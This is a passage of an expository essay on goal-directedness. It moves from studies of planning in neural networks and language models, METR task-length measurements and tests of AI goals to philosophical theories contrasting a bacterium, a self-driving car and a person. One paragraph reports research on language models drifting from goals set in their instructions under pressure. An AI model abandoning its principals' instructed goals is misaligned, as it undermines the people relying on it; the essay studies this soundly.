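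The network's design probably helped, since it has a place for each square of the board and can store intermediate results. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in another game, but they leave open whether a general network would learn to plan in a general environment. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network's final stage so the network could handle bigger boards than it was trained on. It solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both directions, and some of these had far more boxes than it had seen before.

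Neither study tested whether the network could take on a different goal. Editing a route leaves the destination unchanged. To test that, an experimenter would have to change which result is worth having, as Adams and Dickinson did with the rats' food, and see whether the network then planned for the new result. Without a way to learn that boxes now belong in the corners, the network would presumably keep pushing them to the targets.

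### Looking ahead in language models

Language models write one word, or part of a word, at a time, and training mostly rewards them for predicting the next one. This training can still favour looking further ahead, because a good prediction sometimes depends on where the text is going. For example, the second line of a rhyming couplet has to lead up to its last word, and a writer who thinks of the rhyme only when she gets there will often be stuck.

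In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". They found that activity representing "rabbit" was present inside the model before it began the second line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

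As in the Sokoban studies, altering a represented future result changed the steps that led to it. But this evidence covers only a single line of verse, and Lindsey and colleagues found such activity in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed it in the others, or the model may not always plan its rhymes.

Models can also plan in writing. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model trained mainly by reinforcement learning that corrects its own reasoning as it writes. If a model writes down a plan and then follows it, that is evidence that it plans, though the text may leave out some of what led to its choice. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish a mechanism that stores and stabilises a goal from behaviour that only appears goal-directed. These tests matter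 more for large language models than for a Sokoban player, because language models might store a much wider range of goals.

### Tasks that take people hours

The length of the tasks that AI models can complete has grown quickly. METR, which tests AI models, gives them mostly software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth.

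In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR also describes its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust, so nobody can say with much confidence how long the horizon is now.

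A horizon of 16 hours means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. It doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours or looks that far ahead. Part of the improvement may come from making fewer mistakes at each step, and part from repairing more of them. Someone who fixes a program by reading each error message and correcting that line can get through a long job with little foresight. This method alone seems unlikely to be enough for the hardest tasks, but the measure does not distinguish it from planning ahead.

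Completing a long task well also doesn't show that a system has a goal of its own. The goal comes from the person who set the task, and when the task is finished the model may do nothing until it gets another. Evidence of a lasting goal would be the model pursuing the same result across different tasks, or when its instructions called for something else. The theorem by Richens and colleagues suggests that a system must know how the world works to succeed at enough varied, long goals, but that knowledge would be equally useful for any goal.

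### Four ways to test for a goal

In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure of how well a suggested goal predicts a system's choices. For example, a mouse might come to a series of forks, each with cheese down one branch. If it always takes the branch with cheese, the goal of reaching cheese predicts every turn, whereas someone with no idea of the mouse's goal would be right half the time. The suggested goal then scores one bit per fork. If the mouse takes the branch with cheese three times in four, the best prediction based on the cheese scores only about 0.19 bits per fork, and if it turns at random, the score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in small grid worlds.

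A clumsy mouse scores poorly on this measure even if it badly wants the cheese. In *Evaluating the goal-directedness of large language models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to separate willingness from ability. They tested models on the parts of a task, calculated how well each model should do on the whole task if it fully used those abilities, and compared this with how well it did. If a model can measure blocks accurately and can stack them, but builds a poor tower because it didn't measure them, the shortfall isn't due to a lack of skill. Most of the models they tested did not fully use their abilities, and telling them to try harder made only a moderate difference.

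In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues tested whether models keep to a goal over time. They gave models a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to pressure towards competing goals. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns from earlier in the text. This resembles habit, because the model's recent actions began to influence it more than its goal did. These models are now old, so the exact results are weak evidence about current ones.

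The fourth approach looks at how training changes a system internally. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, reason that a system rewarded in only a few situations has to look further ahead than one rewarded at every step. They began with small artificial worlds of ten states and four actions, and trained a classifier to tell good policies from random ones. The most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which good policies did less often.

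They then trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies got feedback on one randomly chosen token in each text, some on ten and some on every token. A classifier learned to distinguish sparse from dense feedback using a copy's internal activity. It also correctly ranked copies trained on a second set of problems by how sparse their feedback had been. Xu and Rivera call the results preliminary. The classifier may also be detecting only how much feedback a copy received, rather than whether it has goals, because sparse feedback on a random token doesn't reward the model for bringing about anything distant.

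### Is there a fact about what the goal is?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such test can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of its objections concern odd cases. For example, if there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good for getting it, so the measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives a score of zero to a mouse searching hard for cheese. This is the old problem of the cat at the empty mousehole. Everitt's method avoids some of these cases by accounting for what the agent can do.

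Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow or relief from hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a wide margin. Each extra condition makes a slightly different goal, and a researcher has to decide which goals to consider before measuring anything. The calculation is also much harder with two mice in the maze, because the best move for each depends on what the other will do.

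Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't help identify its goals, since different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, but their classifiers did no better than chance at telling from the weights which task each network had learned. This result is a good reason not to expect one detector to work on every system. But two networks can store the same solution in quite different arrangements of weights, which makes them hard to compare even if each contains a clear plan. Bush and colleagues had an easier task because they studied one network while it was running and could test their interpretation by changing the network.

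The argument also proves less than its title suggests. Researchers have to choose which goals to compare, but the result of the comparison doesn't depend on them. For example, whether the agent trained on red doors goes to a blue door or a red chair is a matter of fact. But no single number can measure how goal-directed a system is in general. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings, and recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents.

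### Capable and still partly rigid

A single number would be especially misleading if a system pursues goals in some situations and reacts in others. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about risks from advanced AI, distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. A clean system has something like a slot for its goal and a separate, all-purpose ability to work out how to achieve it, so changing the goal would redirect everything the system does. In a messy system, goals, beliefs and skills are tangled together in many local rules and impulses. He suspects people are somewhere in between. They can often do a new task from a description alone, but they also sometimes take a biscuit because they walked past the jar.

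Carlsmith expects AI systems at about human level, and even somewhat above it, to stay messy to some extent, because local rules are faster on familiar tasks. A trader with the right instincts for bonds may do better than one who reasons about every trade, but those instincts would fail in another market. Carlsmith calls such rigid behaviour "sphex-ish", after the digger wasp.

In a messy system, changing the goal may also change how well the system performs. Carlsmith imagines two equally able men who work on a factory farm. One loves the work, and the other hates what happens to the animals but wants the wages to give to an animal charity. The second man has a good reason to work hard, but he will probably do the job worse because his compassion interferes.

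A messy system can still be dangerous, as Carlsmith points out, since people are messy too and they make long-term plans and seek power. But its behaviour is harder to predict from its goal alone. For example, an AI assistant might adjust its whole plan when a customer changes her mind about a holiday, yet still add a hotel to every booking because nearly all the trips in its training had one.

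## Is pursuing a goal different in kind from following a gradient?

A bacterium swims towards sugar, a driverless car heads for an address, and a woman works out how to get to her sister's wedding in another town. All three tend to reach their destination and get back on course if something pushes them off it, but only the woman compares journeys she may never make. Does that make her different in kind from the bacterium, or only more complex? Four current answers classify these three cases differently.

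### Guidance from outside

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock call their general account of goal-directedness field theory. In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) trace the trouble with teleology to Aristotle, who thought that a hammer gets its direction from a craftsman outside it, but an oak gets its direction from its own nature. Babcock and McShea think direction always comes from outside. In their view, anything with a goal sits within a larger physical structure, a field, that steers it wherever it wanders. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) write that the "riddle in time is solved by extension in space", because the field is already there even though the goal lies in the future.

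Young sunflowers, for example, turn to follow the sun across the sky. The parts that bend the stem are inside the plant, but they carry no information about where the sun is. Under a fixed lamp in a greenhouse, the plants stop moving from east to west. Babcock and McShea conclude that the light directs the plant's own bending mechanism. Similarly, a bacterium swims using its own motors, but the sugar gradient determines its average direction.

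The sunflower may contribute more than this. It has an internal daily clock, and during the night it turns back to face east before the sun rises. Babcock and McShea could reply that sunrises shaped the clock over many generations, since they explain a baby's inborn fear of spiders in much the same way. But if they can trace every inner source of direction to an earlier outer one, it is hard to see what would count against their theory.

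Field theory works better for embryos. Cells in an embryo move and specialise along chemical gradients that many cells produce together. These gradients are inside the embryo, but they count as external because they are outside each cell they guide. Babcock and McShea also describe Michael Levin's work on flatworms. If researchers cut off a worm's head and tail and alter the electrical state of the rest, it can grow a head at each end. It does this again after each new cut, although its genes have not changed, so something besides the genes must carry part of the body plan. A field of this kind might explain how a tadpole reliably becomes a frog even though it has no desire to become one.

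McShea and Babcock (2024) write in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* that signals from phone masts direct self-driving cars to their destinations, and elsewhere they mention satellites too. Without such signals, engineers would have to program every turn of the wheel for every possible trip. This is a good argument for getting information from outside, but satellite signals only let a car work out where it is. Two cars side by side receive the same signals even if one is going to the airport and the other to a school. They take different roads because their passengers entered different addresses, and each car works out its route from a stored map. Unlike the sugar gradient, which leads the bacterium to a particular place, the satellite signals are equally useful for going anywhere.

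For people, the guiding field is inside the head. McShea and Babcock describe a man walking to the post office. A neighbour stops him for a chat and a dog chases him off the pavement, but each time his desire to post the letter brings him back to his route. Following David Hume, they hold that thinking alone does not move anyone to act. They suggest that a desire is a large, lasting pattern of brain activity that physically surrounds the smaller mechanisms for thought and movement. Still larger fields, such as the smell from a bakery or an advertising campaign, shape the desire. McShea and Babcock call the proposal about the brain speculative and say it has no positive support yet.

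Even if they are right, this mainly explains persistence. The woman's wish to be at the wedding may keep bringing her mind back to the timetable, but she needs a model of the journey to know that the 9.15 will arrive too late for the last bus.

Every case has the same basic structure, so the differences between them are of degree. A ball in a bowl has one level of guidance, with gravity acting on a solid object. A dung beetle that keeps a straight course by the Milky Way has many fields nested within fields, and many such systems running side by side. McShea and Babcock allow that enough of these differences could add up to something like the gap between living and non-living things. But nesting is a poor measure of looking ahead. A sleeping woman has nearly all the nested systems she has when awake, including those that control her temperature and repair her tissues, but she isn't planning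 anything.

Babcock and McShea also separate having a goal from being an agent, which for them means controlling oneself. In *Agency as Internal Control*, they say that a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than inside one, because nothing external is directing its path, though it swims aimlessly and eventually starves. They accept this consequence and argue that organisms do best when they give up some agency to their surroundings.

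### Too many goals?

A field can be almost anything large that acts steadily on what it contains. Babcock and McShea include Arctic mosquitoes, which take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single caribou and drive the herds towards places with fewer insects. They respond to the objection that the concept is too broad by arguing that the concept of a mechanism is at least as broad.

García-Valdecasas (2025) makes this charge in *Living systems are targeted* (*Biology and Philosophy*), arguing that field theorists overlook a difference between two kinds of process. A terminal process runs down towards equilibrium, as a cup of tea cools to room temperature. A targeted process uses such tendencies to stay away from equilibrium, as a mouse burns food to keep warm in the snow. Living things also produce their own sources of guidance, so they are targeted on themselves as well as on things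 around them.

Babcock and McShea had answered part of this a year earlier. They pointed out that guiding fields can lie inside an organism and that its own parts can produce them. They also gave the example of a hurricane, which is not alive but draws energy from rising warm air, forms an eye and an eye wall that help keep the air flowing, and steadies itself after a disturbance. The hurricane is a problem for the view that only living things hold themselves together in this way, but it does not help with the ball in the bowl, which simply runs down. García-Valdecasas suggests that field theorists could adopt his distinction, and nothing in their theory seems to prevent it.

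The distinction groups the bacterium with the woman, since both use energy to keep themselves from falling apart, while the car uses energy only to get somewhere.

### Goals that belong to what keeps itself going

The parts of a body depend on one another. The heart pumps the blood that keeps the lungs alive, and the lungs supply the oxygen that keeps the heart alive. In 2017 Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich argued that this circular dependence gives organisms goals. What an organism does helps to explain why it still exists. Today's heartbeats, for example, keep the heart alive to beat tomorrow. Mossio and Bich therefore take an organism's goal to be its own continued existence.

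On this account, a bacterium has a goal because the food it reaches maintains the machinery that took it there. The account also explains how a bacterium can make a mistake. A cell that climbs a gradient of methyl-aspartate, which it can't digest, uses energy and gets nothing that helps maintain it. Wright's analysis explains the cell's behaviour by its history, but here the standard for what counts as a mistake comes from how the cell works now.

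Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, list cars with rocks, tables and clouds as things that do not maintain themselves in this way. If a car goes to the wrong town, its passenger misses her appointment, but the car is not harmed. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that behaviourists, cyberneticists and evolutionary biologists, by modelling purpose on artefacts, cast doubt on the distinction between things given a purpose from outside and things that seem to have their own. *On metabolism and machines* (2025) likewise treats the difference between organisms and machines as qualitative.

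On this view the car has no goal of its own, however cleverly it finds its way round a flood. That is reasonable if the question is whose goal it is, since the passenger chose the address. But it would be misleading as a description of how the car works, because the car compares routes on a map and no bacterium does that. A car that drove itself to a charger and ordered its own new tyres would be a borderline case, since it would maintain itself to some extent, and it isn't obvious how much self-maintenance is enough to give it a goal of its own.

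Some very simple things may also wrongly qualify as goal-directed. In autocatalysis, a chemical speeds up the reaction that produces it. García-Valdecasas (2021) argues that such reactions meet the defining conditions of one well-known theory of self-production, although they have no goals.

People also pursue goals that harm them, as when a smoker goes out in the rain for cigarettes or a hunger striker refuses food. This is a different problem, because these would not count as goals if a goal always had to help keep the body going. Barandiaran and Rama hold that behaviour maintains habits as well as the body. They compare a habit to a river, which deepens its bed as it flows and so becomes more likely to keep flowing there. In their view, a single habit is more like a parasite, but habits that support one another form an identity, which a person's goals ultimately serve.

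This works fairly well for the smoker, whose cigarettes may be part of how he works and meets his friends. The hunger striker is a harder case, because her death would end her identity along with her body. If being true to herself for as long as she lives counts as self-maintenance, it is difficult to think of a goal that wouldn't count.

### What failure has to change

Barandiaran and Rama also reject the idea that a goal is whatever state a system settles into. If it were, nobody could fail, and the final goal of every living thing would be to die. They look instead at how behaviour begins, adjusts and ends. A man who finds a 50-euro note in the street was not walking there to find it, but he does bend down to pick it up. For this to count as pursuing a goal, he has to be able to adjust if something gets in his way, and what he does after he stops has to depend on whether he succeeded.

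The woman meets these conditions easily. To be at the wedding, she needs a ticket and a day off work, and she can buy the ticket online or at the station. If there are no trains, she looks for a coach. If there is no way to get there, she may record a speech for someone to play at the party, because she wanted to go for her sister's sake. Each goal is a means to a wider one, so when one fails, she can look for another that serves the same purpose.

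The bacterium can do little of this. It has no second method of reaching the sugar, and it doesn't turn to another task once it arrives. The car does better, since it finds another route when a road is closed and stops at the right door. But it is excluded because its success makes no difference to its own survival or identity, and the bacterium does better on this condition of self-maintenance. Barandiaran and Rama require both self-maintenance and the conditions on behaviour, but these are separate, and only the conditions on behaviour have much to do with planning.

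Their main example supports this. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and a baby of eight to twelve months finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the baby watches. A few seconds later, the baby reaches for A again. Babies make this mistake more often after more trials at A, and less often if they stand for the B trial after sitting for the others. Barandiaran and Rama think that the baby still has the goal of getting the toy, but that the practised reach no longer fits that goal. This explanation is plausible, but it relies only on the mismatch between the reach and the toy, not on whether babies maintain themselves.

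### One quantity for everything

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from the fact that living things stay within a narrow range of states. A fish on a beach is in a state that fish rarely occupy, and he calls its sensations there surprising. The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the observation's probability for a creature of that kind. A temperature reading with probability 0.99 has a surprise of about 0.01, while one with probability 0.0001 has a surprise of about 9.2.

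An organism can't usually work out its surprise directly. Friston proposes that it keeps down another quantity, called free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise:

F = −ln p(o) + D

Here D, which is never negative, measures how far the organism's beliefs about the causes of its sensations are from the best beliefs it could have. The organism can reduce D by changing its beliefs. It can also act to make its sensations less surprising, as the fish does if it flops back into the water.

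To cover planning, Friston and his colleagues add expected free energy. For each possible course of action, the organism estimates how far the results would be from those it prefers and how uncertain it would remain. It then favours the course of action with the lowest total. The woman would first look at the timetable to reduce her uncertainty, then choose a train she expects to arrive in time.

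The account can describe the bacterium and the car in the same terms, with the cell "expecting" to be in rich water and the car "expecting" to be at the address. But the account's weakness is that it fits almost anything. Its mathematics treats preferences as expectations, so a theorist can choose expectations that make any given behaviour unsurprising. Shah made a similar point about the twitching robot, arguing that one can always find a utility function that fits its behaviour.

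Critics have asked why a creature that avoids surprise does not shut itself in a dark room. Friston and others replied that people expect light, food and company, so a dark room would soon surprise them. That is a fair answer, but it explains the behaviour mostly by what people expect, not by their avoiding surprise. Friston accepts that no experiment could refute his principle, which he has compared with the principle of least action in physics. Least action also applies to thrown stones, and a principle that general can't show how a woman planning a journey differs from a stone.

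Specific models based on the principle can still be wrong, and they differ in whether they require prediction. A system that only keeps its present free energy down can do so by reacting, but one that compares the expected free energy of several actions has to predict what each would lead to. In 2021 Beren Millidge and colleagues argued that expected free energy isn't just free energy projected into the future, because the direct projection would discourage an organism from seeking information, whereas expected free energy encourages it. If they are right, the account covers planning only with an extra assumption.

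### Goals as a way of predicting

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when it is useful to treat something as if it had beliefs and goals. One could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits or program, but it is usually much quicker to assume that the computer wants to win and will find a good move. Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance.

In one of Dennett's examples, Martians can calculate how every particle on Earth will move. A woman learns by telephone that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to buy some wine. Anyone who hears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martians can predict this too, but only by an enormous calculation. They would also miss that the husband would have taken another road if the usual one had been closed. Dennett therefore thought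 that goals are real patterns in behaviour, although people see them only when they take the right stance.

Okasha treats some of the goals that biologists ascribe to animals as useful fictions, like the reasons they give for a rat killing its malformed young. Babcock and McShea, by contrast, insist that field theory is not a convenient shortcut, because researchers can detect fields and often measure them.

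The fair test of a goal is whether it predicts new behaviour better than an equally simple alternative explanation. For a bacterium, one alternative is the rule that it tumbles less when the concentration of an attractant is rising. If the cell were simply seeking food, it would ignore methyl-aspartate, an attractant it cannot use as food. The rule predicts that the cell will swim towards methyl-aspartate, and it does, so in this case the rule predicts better than the goal and is nearly as simple.

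Knowing the car's destination address is better than knowing any list of turns, because the address also lets us predict what the car will do when the police close a road. But if the car's map is out of date, someone who knows only the address will be surprised when the car heads for a bridge that no longer exists, so she also needs to know what is on the map.

The advantage is greatest for the woman. Suppose she hears on the radio that there will be a train strike on the day of the wedding, and books a coach. Bennett's reason for crediting animals with beliefs and desires applies here, because she could have learned about the strike in many ways and a sceptic would need a separate rule for each.

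The usefulness of describing behaviour in terms of goals also depends on who is predicting it. Thinking that a bacterium wants sugar may help a child who knows nothing about receptors predict what it will do, but a biologist gains nothing from it. To learn something about the bacterium, and not only about the child, we have to compare the goal-based description with the best short description anyone could give.

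### Degree or kind?

| | Bacterium | Guided car | Person planning a journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field theory | the sugar gradient guides it | signals guide it, but don't fix its destination | desires guide her as fields within the brain |
| Self-maintenance | has a goal of its own | serves its passenger's goal | has goals of her own, each a means to a wider one |
| Free energy | keeps present free energy down | fits the same description | also compares expected free energy |
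| Intentional stance | a simple rule predicts it better | its address and map predict it well | her goals and beliefs predict far more than any short list of rules |

Field theory and the intentional stance both make goal-seeking a matter of degree. The free energy principle applies to the bacterium, the car and the woman, but a system either compares the expected results of its actions or it doesn't. Self-maintenance theorists and García-Valdecasas defend a difference in kind, but it is between living things and everything else, so it puts the bacterium in the same group as the woman and the car in another.

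Brain recordings could count against field theory as an account of people. In one common model, which Babcock and McShea mention, a decision to act passes along a chain from the front of the brain to the areas that control movement. If desires work only through such chains, without surrounding the mechanisms they guide, the theory fails for human planning. Researchers can also test whether models based on expected free energy predict better than simpler models when people will stop to gather information. To test the intentional stance, they can compare how well goal-based and rule-based descriptions predict behaviour in situations that were not used to choose either description.

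The self-maintenance account is harder to test than claims about prediction, because two people can agree about everything a car does and still disagree about whether the goal is the car's own. To test for prediction, experimenters can check whether a system changes course before it has tried the new route. A car that takes a different first turn after it receives a report that a bridge is closed would pass this test. A bacterium would fail it, even though it keeps itself alive.
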